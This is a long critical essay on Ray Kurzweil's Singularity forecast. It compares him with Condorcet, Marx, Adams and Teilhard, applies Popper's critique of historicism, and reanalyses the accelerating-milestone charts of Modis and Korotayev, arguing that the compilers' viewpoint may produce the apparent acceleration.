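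Mead's comparison helps explain why forecasts of a Singularity arouse such strong feelings. But he groups these expectations by the size of the change, not by people's reasons for expecting it. World peace could come gradually, and a nuclear war could break out in a stagnant economy. He also writes that ChatGPT arrived a few years ahead of Adams's date of about 2025. But Adams had forecast that thought would reach its limit, which is not what happened, and his date depended on the decision to count in years.

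### Documented influence and mere resemblance

In the first chapter of his 2005 book, Kurzweil traces the Singularity through von Neumann, Good, Vinge and Moravec. He adds two contemporaries, the Australian writer Damien Broderick, who called the coming acceleration "the Spike", and the futurist John Smart. Moravec and Broderick both read his manuscript. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke was another influence, and The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* points out that Kurzweil still quotes Clarke's 1962 collection *Profiles of the Future*. They all wrote about technology in the twentieth century or later, and none of them is a philosopher of history.

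O'Gieblyn (2017), in *God in the Machine*, traces the transhumanist movement, to which Kurzweil belongs, back to Teilhard through his friend Julian Huxley. In a 1951 lecture, Huxley proposed a non-religious version of Teilhard's ideas and called it "transhumanism". Steinhart describes a second route, through the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who developed their own Omega Point theory in 1986. Moravec drew on their theory, and Kurzweil drew on Moravec, although mainly for his estimates of computing power.

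Wiley tries to show a direct link between Teilhard and Kurzweil. He notes that Teilhard's name never appears in Kurzweil's 2005 book, although *Wired* and several popular books had revived Teilhard's reputation in the 1990s. Wiley thinks Kurzweil could hardly have missed this, and treats the omission as evidence of influence. But Kurzweil could have known of Teilhard's theory without taking anything from it, and we would also expect the omission if he owed Teilhard nothing.

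Kurzweil says the law came from his work as an inventor in the 1970s, when he decided that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong and began to track how fast components were improving. This is a plausible origin for his charts of computer prices, which have no equivalent in Teilhard. It is a less plausible origin for his sixth epoch, in which the universe "wakes up", because an inventor doesn't need that idea to decide when to launch a product. If Teilhard influenced Kurzweil, he more likely influenced that idea.

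Kurzweil also differs from Teilhard. The theologian Ilia Delio, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Ultrahumanism*, rejects Steinhart's reading because she thinks Teilhard wanted to deepen biological life, not to escape its limits through technology. Lambert (2020), in *Teilhard de Chardin et le « transhumain »*, finds a contradiction in Teilhard's view of human evolution, but also an ethics of charity and fraternity that he thinks could correct dangerous tendencies in transhumanism. Kurzweil's history ends with intelligence spreading through space, which Teilhard, according to Steinhart himself, considered a dead end because matter can support only a finite amount of thought.

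If Condorcet, Adams and Kurzweil each noticed acceleration independently, their agreement is stronger evidence for it than one observer's account. If they were all retelling a Christian story about the end of time, their agreement adds nothing. Kurzweil quotes a remark by Smart that favours independence. Smart suggests that people noticed long ago that their children were born into a more complex world, and that this may have inspired much of the West's apocalyptic thinking. On that view, the acceleration came before the religious stories. But technology in the ancient world changed too slowly for most people to notice within a lifetime.

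### Kurzweil beside Condorcet, Marx, Adams and Teilhard

| | Direction | Mechanism | End state | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | More knowledge, equality and health | Science and teaching improve each other | None | History of the sciences |
| Marx | More productive power | Technology outgrows property rules, and classes fight | Communism, no date | Feudalism giving way to capitalism |
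| Adams | Faster thought | Nature's forces attract the mind | Limit of thought in 1921 or about 2025 | Coal output and the history of ideas |
| Teilhard | More complexity and consciousness | Education, machines and research drive one another | Omega Point, perhaps in millions of years | Fossils and modern communications |
| Kurzweil | More powerful information technology | People use each generation of tools to build the next | Singularity around 2045, then an intelligent universe | Computer prices and major events in history |

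Kurzweil's account of how progress accelerates is closest to those of Condorcet and Teilhard, who also thought that the products of progress speed up further progress. He and Condorcet faced the same objection, that human minds will eventually be unable to keep up. Condorcet answered that people would organise knowledge better, while Kurzweil expects them to enlarge the mind itself. Both also expected people to live longer. Condorcet thought lifespans would grow with no known limit, but did not expect immortality. Kurzweil writes that people will live as long as they want, which he calls "subtly different" from living for ever.

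Kurzweil, like Marx, believes that technology drives the rest of society, and he gives a similar explanation of why nobody can stop developing it. He calls continued development an "economic imperative", because a company or nation that gave it up would lose to its competitors. This pressure, like the competition between capitalists in Marx's theory, involves no cosmic purpose. But Marx expected the crucial change to come from a struggle over property, while politics hardly matters in Kurzweil's theory. Kurzweil writes that two world wars, the cold war and many economic upheavals failed to make "the slightest dent" in the trends.

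Hegel is the most distant from Kurzweil of his supposed predecessors. Both describe a rise towards mind or spirit, but Hegel, unlike Kurzweil, did not base his argument on rates of growth.

### The charge that it is a religion

The technology writer George Gilder described Kurzweil's views as a substitute for people who have lost their religious faith. Kurzweil quotes this remark and calls it understandable, but says he was never looking for a replacement for religion. He gave the same answer at the Singularity Summit in 2008. According to *Ray Kurzweil* (2008), a note on his press website, he said the idea of the Singularity came from more than thirty years of research on trends. He also admitted that it does some of what religions have tried to do, such as forestalling death.

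His book also contains a less guarded exchange with Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. Gates says that he agrees with 99 percent of Kurzweil's ideas but that the optimism is "almost a religious faith". Kurzweil replies that people need a new religion based on respect for consciousness and the importance of knowledge. Gates asks whether it has a God, and Kurzweil answers, "Not yet, but there will be". He means the universe once intelligence has filled it. This God would be the result of evolution, whereas Teilhard's already exists and draws evolution forward.

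O'Gieblyn bases the charge of disguised religion on her own experience. She left Bible school and lost her faith, then read Kurzweil and became absorbed in transhumanism. Her teachers had divided history into stages that ended with Christ's return and a transformed world. Kurzweil also divided history into stages and promised bodies free from disease and a remade earth, but he cited science as his authority. She concludes that transhumanist theories are a secular outgrowth of Christian beliefs about the end of the world, though few transhumanists would admit it.

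Kurzweil's reply about origins does not fully answer this. A person can arrive at an idea by plotting prices and still find that it meets a religious need, for himself or his readers. Kurzweil also had a strong personal reason to hope the Singularity would come on time. He would be 97 in 2045, and by 2005 he was taking large numbers of supplements in order to live until medicine could keep him alive indefinitely. This motive is a good reason to check whether he chose his examples fairly, though it does not show that he didn't.

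Bess's version is more serious, because he says that Kurzweil's theory rests on faith and that no observation could confirm or refute it. To see whether history has a final purpose, one would have to stand outside history and look at all of it. This objection applies to Kurzweil's claim about the purpose of the universe, but not to his forecasts for computers, which anyone can check against actual prices. Even a theory of the whole universe can sometimes fail a test. Barrow and Tipler's Omega Point theory required the universe to collapse, and Steinhart thinks it was refuted when astronomers found that the universe is expanding ever faster.

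Bess also complains that Kurzweil has no sense of the tragic. Bess thinks that after Auschwitz, Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, nobody should speak confidently of humanity's destiny. This criticism fits Teilhard better, since he felt sure that no catastrophe would end humanity early. Kurzweil spends a long chapter on engineered viruses, self-replicating machines and hostile AI, and says that nobody can yet devise a strategy certain to give future AI human values. He still expects the good uses of technology to outweigh the bad, but he doesn't present this as guaranteed.

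Kurzweil comes closest to faith in his belief that every problem has an idea that will solve it, and that people can find that idea. He opens the 2005 book with this belief, though it is less conspicuous than his remarks about God. He says he was brought up to revere human creativity, and calls this the religion he was raised with. His forecast depends on a version of the belief, since he expects engineers to find a new way of computing whenever the old one reaches its limits.

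### Measured trends and predictions that can fail

Kurzweil went beyond his predecessors by measuring a trend in natural units, projecting it forward and attaching many smaller predictions to the years before the Singularity. Readers can therefore find out long before 2045 whether he is going wrong. Condorcet's readers had no comparable way to check his theory, and Marx named no year by which capitalism should have fallen. Adams did give dates, and von Foerster and his students fitted their equation to population figures, so neither dates nor data alone set Kurzweil apart.

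In 2005, for example, Kurzweil predicted that microscopic robots in the blood would give full protection against viruses during the 2020s. Nobody had anything like these robots at the end of 2026, with three years of the decade left.

Popper thought that people who believe in laws of history usually keep their theories by never counting failed predictions against them. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* gives a "law of increasing technological complexity" as a modern example, because believers can interpret almost any new fact in its light. Kurzweil is open to some of this criticism, because he still predicts the Singularity for 2045 although his original calculation no longer leads to that date.

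### Popper's first argument: a trend is not a law

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked "historicism", by which he meant the belief that social scientists can discover the laws of history and use them to predict its course. He had Marx, Comte and Mill in mind.

Popper argues that a scientific explanation needs both a universal law and a statement of the conditions in the particular case. Suppose a thread breaks. The law is that threads of this kind break under any weight above one pound, and the condition is that somebody hung two pounds on this one. To predict from the law whether a given thread will break, one must also know the weight hung on it.

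A trend is only a description of what has happened in one place over some period. It will continue if the conditions that produced it continue. Popper's example is Marx's claim that societies accumulate more and more means of production, such as factories and machines. This accumulation would be unlikely to continue if the population were shrinking fast. Popper accused historicists of believing in "absolute trends", which continue whatever the conditions. He thought they believed in such trends because they could not imagine the conditions changing, and he called this a poverty of imagination.

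Popper added that the history of life, or of human society, has happened only once, so scientists have no new cases on which to test a law about it. Someone who has watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, cannot predict from this that it will turn into a butterfly.

Bess gives an example of a trend that destroys its own conditions. In a nuclear explosion, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split two more, so the number of splitting atoms doubles repeatedly within microseconds. The doubling stops when the uranium runs out or the blast scatters it.

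He is less convincing when he argues that Kurzweil's figures are absurd in themselves. At the rate of progress in 2000, Kurzweil says, the achievements of the twentieth century would take twenty years. Bess gives the next two steps as 14 and 7 years, keeps halving, and finds that the fifteenth step takes about eight hours. But steps that halve every time belong to hyperbolic growth. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, as Kurzweil assumes, the first n steps together take

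10 · log₂(1 + 1.386n) years.

The first four steps then take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth takes about 11 months. A twentieth century's worth of progress in 11 months is still hard to imagine, but it is far less extreme than the same progress in eight hours.

### Whether Kurzweil mistakes a trend for a law

Kurzweil has described the status of his law in different ways. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he wrote that Moore's law would be dead by 2020, but that another technology would take over from the chip "without missing a beat" because the law of accelerating returns is "a basic attribute of the nature of time and chaos" (quoted in Across the Sundering Seas, *The Age of Spiritual Machines, or the faith of modernity*, 2020). The law, described this way, is an absolute trend in Popper's sense. Kurzweil's prediction has not held, since computers in 2026 still run on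 chips and the trend has slowed.

He was more careful in reply to Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) says that one may extend an exponential trend only after checking that methods are available to support it and will not run into their limits. He says this is why he discusses future hardware and software at such length. Popper would have had no objection to the form of this argument, because it makes the forecast conditional and a critic can then ask whether the conditions hold.

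In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen did not seem to have read his 2005 book. In a passage that Al Fin (2011) quotes, he argued that most scientific laws are not physical laws either, but emerge from large numbers of smaller events, as the laws of thermodynamics do. The pressure of a gas is predictable even though nobody can say where one molecule will go. Similarly, he thinks the industry as a whole improves at a steady rate, although nobody can say which engineer will succeed.

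The analogy is partly right, because combined results are often more predictable than the events behind them. But physicists have tested the gas laws on many samples under controlled conditions, while there is only one history of computing to study. Gas molecules also move more or less independently, while chip companies share suppliers, customers and ideas. Unlike molecules, chipmakers can also respond to forecasts. They used Moore's law for decades to set their research targets, so the trend continued partly because people expected it to. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the prophecy that led Oedipus to kill his father.

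Kurzweil also has an answer to Popper's point about the single caterpillar. The history of technology is unique, but it contains many technologies, and one can test his law on each of them. This makes his theory more testable than Popper's argument would suggest. But the tests do not all favour him. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* acknowledges his many charts of exponential growth but objects that he leaves out plenty of technologies that have not followed the law.

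His argument from the world wars is also weaker than it looks. A trend's survival through very different conditions is good evidence that it does not depend on them, but governments at war spent heavily on computing for codebreaking and artillery tables. The wars therefore do not show what would happen to the trend if investment collapsed, and his theory depends on investment more than on any other condition.

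### Popper's second argument: nobody can know future discoveries now

Popper came to think that his first argument only showed historicism to be a poor method. In the preface to the 1957 book he offered what he regarded as a refutation. The blog ayjay reproduces his summary, which in outline runs:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow.
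3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism fails.

Popper's argument depends mostly on its second step. Someone who predicted in 1890 that Einstein would discover relativity, and who could say what the theory was, would already have known it, so it would not have been a future discovery. Popper argued that this holds for any predictor, including a machine, because none can calculate its own future results before it gets them.

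Critics have often thought that Popper chose his target to suit his argument. *Historical Laws*, a 1959 article in *Partisan Review*, objects that he describes historicism selectively, which lets him connect it with totalitarianism. Mises Wire mentions the reply that Marx described tendencies, not inevitable outcomes. If so, Marx was not a historicist in Popper's sense, but Popper's general argument against historicism would still stand.

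The weakness in Popper's argument that matters for Kurzweil is the move from step 2 to step 3. Even if people cannot predict what they will discover, they may be able to predict other things that depend on discovery. In 1965 nobody could have described the machines that print today's chips, yet Moore's law held for decades. Similarly, an insurer does not know which houses will burn down next year, but can estimate how many will. Popper accepted a limited version of this point, saying that his argument leaves room for predictions, in economics for example, about what will happen under stated conditions.

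Popper's objection does not rule out Kurzweil's forecast of the price of computing, because Kurzweil predicts how much computing a dollar will buy and leaves open how engineers will achieve it. Kurzweil's record supports this distinction. He was wrong to bet on reverse-engineering the brain as the route to AI and on carbon nanotubes as the successor to the chip, but he was much closer to right about the price trend.

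But Popper's argument does apply where Kurzweil needs a particular discovery to be possible, most clearly in the sixth epoch, when intelligence from Earth fills the universe. This will take billions of years unless people find a way round the speed of light. If they find one, Kurzweil thinks intelligence could fill the universe before the end of the twenty-second century. He would bet that they will find one within a couple of hundred years, though he admits that this is speculation.

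A successor to the chip is an intermediate case. One can reasonably predict that companies will search for it, but not that they will find it.

### Between engineering and prophecy

Popper also distinguished prophecy from what he called technological prediction. A prophecy is a prediction of something people cannot prevent, such as a typhoon. A technological prediction is about what will happen if people take certain steps, for instance that a shelter built in a certain way will survive the typhoon. Popper thought social scientists should make technological predictions.

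The philosopher Mark Silcox, in *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, places the Singularity on the border between the two. Human ingenuity would produce it, so people can discuss how to bring it about, as engineers do. But writers also say it would show the permanent limits of human reason, since nobody could foresee what the new minds would do. Silcox discusses novels by Iain M. Banks and a short story by Bruce Sterling about human life alongside superior machines. He concludes that such attempts to imagine the future are reason to doubt, even more than Popper did, how well people can understand their own history.

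This objection is stronger against Vinge than against Kurzweil, because Vinge thought we could not know what would follow superhuman intelligence. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil compares the Singularity to the boundary of a black hole, which is hard but not impossible to see past. But the more confident he is about the sixth epoch, the more he must assume that earlier experience is still a guide after the Singularity. If minds a billion times more capable than ours are coming, it is hard to see how he can know that they will want to fill the universe with computers.

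Kurzweil moves from prediction to prophecy when he calls the Singularity "the inevitable next step in the evolutionary process". He writes that the only conceivable way to stop the acceleration would be a worldwide totalitarian government that gave up the idea of progress. Popper complained of this inability to imagine other conditions. The acceleration could also stop if investors lost interest, if each improvement cost more than it earned, or if no successor to the chip worked. Kurzweil himself describes ways in which new technology could kill everyone, which would also stop progress.

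The word matters less than the reasons behind it, and Kurzweil could drop it without changing any of his charts. He would then predict that the Singularity will come around 2045 if investment keeps growing, engineers keep finding new methods, software keeps pace and no catastrophe intervenes. Steinhart, though sympathetic, recommends something similar when he says that nobody can infer that humanity will certainly reach the fifth or sixth epoch, only that there is some probability of it. In a blog essay on the Singularity, Christian Perone likewise objects to people's claims that such predictions are scientific, not to the predictions themselves.

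### What failed predecessors should do to our confidence

None of this history refutes Kurzweil's forecast, because a belief can have a disreputable origin and still be true. Chemistry grew partly out of alchemy. O'Gieblyn describes Roger Bacon as looking for an elixir of life in the thirteenth century, and Bacon was also a pioneer of experimental science. It would also be a mistake to trust the forecast because clever people believe it. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* replies that clever people also believe in resurrection and reincarnation.

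The failed dates count against the method that produced them rather than directly against 2045. Every forecast of an earlier date had to fail whether the Singularity happens in 2045 or never, so Adams's mistake about 1921 does not help to decide between the two. But thoughtful people have repeatedly extended a rising curve to a turning point in history and been wrong, so a new forecast of the same kind deserves a low starting probability.

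Evidence can raise a low initial probability. Suppose someone gives Kurzweil's forecast one chance in ten, or odds of 1 to 9, and then finds evidence that is three times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. The odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the odds to 9 to 9, a probability of 50%. These numbers are illustrative, and people will disagree about the starting figure. Someone who compares Kurzweil with prophets of the end of history will choose a lower one than someone who compares him with forecasters of computer prices.

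The earlier failures also show where to look for errors. Adams's date changed with the unit of time, Teilhard had no unit for complexity, and von Foerster's equation depended on people continuing to have large families. Kurzweil's figures for computing avoid the first two problems, since anyone can count calculations and dollars. His larger claim, that evolution as a whole has been speeding up for billions of years, has no such unit. He supports it with a chart of major events, which depends on someone's judgment about which events were major.

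## The chart of accelerating milestones, and whether it measures anything (2002 to 2020)

Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" appears near the start of his 2005 book. Each dot stands for one major event, from the origin of life to the personal computer. Its horizontal position shows how long ago the event happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the dots lie close to a straight line. By Kurzweil's dates, complex cells appeared two billion years after the first life, but the World Wide Web came only fourteen years after the personal computer.

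Kurzweil picked these events himself and expected readers to object that other events would show a different trend. So he added a chart that combines fifteen lists, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Another chart shows the "canonical milestones" that the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had distilled from such lists. The trend looks the same in all these charts.

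### How Modis made his list

For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis gathered 302 dates from thirteen lists. He sorted them into time bins that get longer further back in time, choosing the bins so that each would contain one cluster of dates. He took the peak of each cluster as a milestone. The version Kurzweil used has 27 milestones, from the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago, to the internet and the human genome, which Modis dated to 1995.

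Modis wanted to measure complexity, for which he had no unit. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and he assumed that all his milestones were equally important. It follows that

complexity added = constant / years until the next milestone.

By this definition, the cluster that includes the transistor added 55 times as much complexity as the cluster that includes writing, only because the next milestone came after 45 years instead of 2,470. The chart therefore contains no information beyond the dates of the events someone listed.

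Modis was unhappy with Kurzweil's use of his data. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of Kurzweil's book, he admits that he had little success finding independent sources. He had written one list himself and added the dates to another, by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. Only Sagan's list had its own dates for the whole period from the Big Bang to the present. Kurzweil counted fifteen lists, but one of them was the average of thirteen others.

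### Korotayev's reanalysis

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned the gaps between Modis's milestones into rates, so that a gap of 50 years becomes 0.02 milestones a year. He then looked for the curve that fitted best. With y for the number of milestones per year and t for the year, it was

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t).

R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when every point lies on the curve, was 0.999. Under the equation, the gap to the next milestone is always about half the time left until 2029. Milestones came about a million years apart two million years ago, a thousand years apart around the year 29, and a century apart around 1829.

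This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1, although Kurzweil calls it exponential. On Korotayev's curve, the rate of progress took 64 years to double from 1900 and would take 14 years to double from 2000. Kurzweil's estimate that it doubles every decade matches the curve only around 2009. Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil does not notice that his milestone charts follow the same curve as y = 1/x, which he graphs a few pages later to explain what a mathematical singularity is.

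Some of the confusion arises because some people count milestones and others count years. The gap between successive milestones shrinks by a roughly constant factor, so the trend is exponential in the number of milestones and hyperbolic in years.

Korotayev then repeated the analysis on a list of 20 events by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Panov and Modis did not know of each other's work and had no source in common. Only the origin of life has much the same name and date on both lists. Yet Panov's list gave almost the same equation, again with an R² of 0.999, and a singularity in 2027, the same date as in the doomsday equation of 1960.

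The R² of 0.999 makes the fit look better than it is. Korotayev's figure applies to the logarithms of the rates, and the gaps between milestones range from 45 years to 6 billion years, so even large errors look small. The gap after the first stone tools is 47% longer than his fitted curve implies, and the gap after the first mammals is a third shorter.

The date is also very uncertain. R² stays above 0.998 if the singularity is set at 2000, 2045 or 2100 and the other constants are refitted. Only the last few milestones have much influence on the date. If Modis had included the personal computer, as Kurzweil did on his own chart, and dated it to 1975, the best-fitting date would have been about 2010. Korotayev himself says the close agreement between the three dates is largely a coincidence.

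### Why Korotayev and Modis expect a slowdown

Korotayev does not expect technology to take off in 2029. His main reason is that world population followed the same kind of curve until the early 1970s, and then its growth slowed. He thinks population and milestones are part of one process, in which more people produce more inventions and inventions allow more people to live. If so, milestones should become less frequent as population growth slows, and he believes this began a few decades before 2027.

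As evidence he cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, which show that the human population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's milestones and the next, while the gaps between milestones shrank by about the same factor. But this match would appear even if population growth had nothing to do with the milestones. As long as population is inversely proportional to the time left until 2027, it grows 2.7-fold whenever that time shrinks 2.7-fold, whichever events mark the steps. Human population also cannot explain why the curve fits the billions of years before there were people.

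In 2002, Modis reached a similar forecast by fitting two curves to his milestones. On the first, each gap between milestones is a constant fraction of the one before, so the next gaps would last 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and infinitely many milestones would fit into about 25 years. The second is an S-curve for total accumulated complexity. On this curve, milestones come faster until the midpoint, which he put at about 1990, and then more slowly, so the next gaps would last 38, 45 and 69 years.

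Modis preferred the S-curve because it fitted somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%, and because he thought the other curve's forecast was absurd. The better fit is weak evidence because the two curves differ mainly at the recent end, where he took the dates largely from his own list. He could not estimate the error in those dates by comparing sources, so he gave them the average error of the others. By 2006 he thought there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously". Infinitely many milestones would be absurd, so the acceleration must end, but that doesn't tell us whether it ends in 1990 or 2090.

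Modis's forecasts have had mixed success. In an update to the 2002 paper, he notes that the first curve predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. The S-curve predicted one around 2033. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counts AI as the next milestone and dates it to 2023. That puts it 28 years after the internet, between the 13 years predicted by the first curve and the 38 predicted by the S-curve. The gap was also shorter than the previous one of 45 years, so by his measure change was still speeding up. He now expects the next milestone between 2050 and 2052.

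Korotayev's equation, taken literally, puts the milestones after 1995 in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Someone looking for them could name deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 and the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Modis treats all of this as a single milestone. Without a rule for what counts as one event, Korotayev and Modis can each claim that the record supports their curve.

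### How a list-maker could produce the curve

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised the basic objection in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), asking whether such trends just connect an arbitrary selection of milestones. An arbitrary selection would not normally produce a straight line, but later critics explained why this one does.

A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), considers someone who wants to cover billions of years and also include recent events that readers care about. An ordinary timeline would squeeze all of human history into the last dot. The obvious solution is a timeline with equally spaced marks for 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on, and about the same number of events between each pair of marks. Each event is then younger than the one before by a constant factor, r. If an event happened T years ago, the next one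 happened T/r years ago, and

gap = T − T/r = T · (1 − 1/r).

The gap between an event and the next is proportional to the event's age, which gives a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. With r = 2, each gap is half the event's age, T, so the rate is 2/T. Korotayev's equation has 2.054 in place of the 2.

Suppose that two people, one in 1900 and one in 2000, follow this rule and make each event half as old as the last.

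| Age when the list is made | Gap to next event | Date on the 1900 list | Date on the 2000 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 years | 800 years | 300 | 400 |
| 800 years | 400 years | 1100 | 1200 |
| 400 years | 200 years | 1500 | 1600 |
| 200 years | 100 years | 1700 | 1800 |
| 100 years | 50 years | 1800 | 1900 |
| 50 years | 25 years | 1850 | 1950 |
| 25 years | – | 1875 | 1975 |

The 1900 and 2000 lists perfectly fit 2/(1900 − t) and 2/(2000 − t) respectively, so each compiler would find that history was accelerating towards a singularity in the year of writing. On a real list, the singularity date tends to come out somewhat later, because people are slow to recognise recent events as milestones, which makes the last gap too long for the pattern. The last gap on Modis's list is 45 years, but it would be 25 if the gaps kept halving.

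Both real lists roughly follow the rule. The table shows how many events each list has in each tenfold step back from 2000. An event on a boundary goes in the more recent row.

| Years before 2000 | Modis | Panov |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 3 | 2 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 4 | 2 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3 | 2 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 | 2 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 | 3 |
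| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 to 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 to 10 | 1 | 1 |

Modis's method made this pattern likely, since his bins lengthened logarithmically and he took one milestone from each. He says he chose these bins because the dates visibly clustered that way, but the people who wrote the original lists may have spaced their events that way too.

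In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber offers, in earnest, a list of milestones that are each half as far from 2040 as the one before. Counting in human lifetimes of 80 years, he places the spread of modern humans 512 lifetimes before 2040, the bow and arrow at 256, agriculture at 128, and so on down to the personal computer and the web at half a lifetime. He warns readers not to trust the list. He says he was born in 1963 and would like to see the end point, so he may have noticed only the patterns that suited him. He also suggests that individuals and societies may give equal space in memory to periods that double in length as they recede, which would always make history seem to speed up towards the present.

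Kevin Drum (2005), a blogger at *Washington Monthly*, extended the straight line on Kurzweil's chart to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that a graph with two logarithmic axes shows only that change has accelerated in the past, and that nobody can validly extend it. For forecasts, he recommended an ordinary time axis, like the one on his chart of how fast people adopt inventions. In a 2006 talk, he said that the telephone took half a century to reach a quarter of the US population and the web took seven years.

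Adoption times are better evidence, because anyone can count users, but they cover little more than a century and measure how quickly a product spreads. Kurzweil's reply also means that the milestone chart doesn't support any date for the Singularity, despite its title, because a line on which the gaps between milestones stay proportional to their age reaches zero at the present, whatever year that is.

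### Whether agreement between lists answers the objection

Kurzweil's main defence is that many lists show the same acceleration, but the lists agree less than his combined chart suggests. Sagan, who had the only complete list with dates, fitted the history of the universe into a calendar year, in which a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. The gaps between events on his list stay at roughly 40 million years from the Cambrian period, when most animal groups appeared, to the early primates. They stay at about 500 years from the first Egyptian dynasties to the present.

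Modis noticed this and attributed it to the calendar format, because Sagan seemed to pick one event for each day and later one for each second. That explanation is probably right, but by the same reasoning, a timeline marked in powers of ten can lead someone to pick events that get closer and closer together.

Another of the fifteen lists shows how much the reference year matters. Richard Coren, who wrote a book on evolution as a growth of information, gave the ages of printing and electronic computing by counting back from 2140. This makes printing 3.6 times as old as computing, but counting back from 2000 makes it ten times as old.

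Korotayev makes a better argument from independence. He had serious doubts about both lists until he found that Modis and Panov had used entirely different sources and still produced the same curve. This rules out copying. But both men were writing around 2000, for readers who knew far more about the twentieth century than about the twelfth, so the curves may match because both men viewed history from the same point in time.

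The two men chose mostly different events, but this does not settle the matter either. If history contains an objective series of turning points, independent experts ought to name more of the same ones. Korotayev could answer that there are many real turning points, which become more frequent over time, and that any fair sample of them would show the same acceleration. But a sample biased towards recent events would show it too.

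Modis has considered the objection more seriously than most defenders of such lists. In 2012 he wrote that fading memory "by itself would suffice to explain" the pattern. In the 2025 paper he replies that people do not forget the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too recent for anyone to have forgotten much.

This deals with forgetting, but a compiler who remembers every invention of the nineteenth century can still combine several into one milestone. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) points out that Kurzweil's chart treats the telephone, electricity and radio as a single event, although each was arguably as revolutionary as the computer. If they were plotted as three events about 15 years apart, the chart's line would no longer be straight. One could then argue that a major invention has arrived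 every 15 to 20 years since the industrial revolution, with no acceleration.

The chart would look much the same with or without a real acceleration, so it is not evidence for one. Change may still have accelerated, and hardly anyone doubts that tools changed faster in the twentieth century than in the Stone Age. The *Special Present* post itself suggests that population growth could explain the acceleration of the last two thousand years, if each billion people produce about two breakthroughs a century.

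### Lists from other centuries

We can distinguish between the two explanations by fitting Korotayev's equation to lists compiled in different centuries. If milestones really are converging on a date near 2029, old lists should give roughly that date too. If the pattern comes from the compiler's point of view, later lists should give later dates.

On Korotayev's curve, milestones around 1525 came about 245 years apart, so someone writing then should have found few events of major importance in living memory. But Schmidhuber imagines a historian of that year who lists the arrival of movable-type printing in Europe around 1444, Columbus's Atlantic crossing 48 years later, and the start of the Reformation some 24 years after that. Because the gaps halve, the historian predicts that history will converge around 1540. *A Cute Gimmick* does the same for 1906, using the printing press, steam engine,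 railway, telegraph, telephone and radio. Each gap on that list is between 30% and 60% of the time left until 1906, much as on Modis's list for 2000.

These examples show what to look for, but they are not evidence, because people writing in 2006 invented both lists. The test needs universal histories, chronicles and encyclopaedias written without this question in mind. Condorcet's stages of 1795 are a possible start, though we can date only a few of their boundaries. Adams's phases are no use, since he calculated the later ones from a formula.

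Deleting everything after 1525 from Modis's list would not work either. He and his sources chose the earlier events from a late-twentieth-century viewpoint, so the remaining dates would still converge near 2000.

The comparison would also have to leave out geology and most of prehistory, which a compiler in 1525 knew nothing about. Only eight of Modis's 27 milestones fall within the last five thousand years, so a single old list would give a very rough date. Averaging out the errors would take dozens of lists from each century, but even a rough date could be enough to tell 1540 from 2029.

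## Objections from historians of technology and forecasters (2005 to 2026)

A milestone list records when an invention first appeared, not how many people used it or what it did for them. Kurzweil's charts of computer prices don't have this fault, but they cover only one industry. Historians and economists who looked at other fields have often found that progress was fastest around the middle of the twentieth century or earlier.

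### Technologies in use

The British historian David Edgerton thinks historians pay too much attention to inventions and too little to what people do with them. *The Shock of the Old* (Edgerton, 2008) looks instead at the things people use at a given time, however old they are. Steam power, which most people associate with the early industrial revolution, was more important in 1900 than in 1800. The world burned more coal in 2000 than in 1950 or 1900. Since the late 1960s, factories have produced many more bicycles than cars each year.

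These examples show that old technologies last, but they don't measure the speed of change. Coal use rose partly because there were more people, and a farmer can plough with bullocks and still own a mobile phone. The steam example even helps Kurzweil a little, because if a technology can have its greatest effect a century after its invention, we can learn little about AI's eventual importance from its present use.

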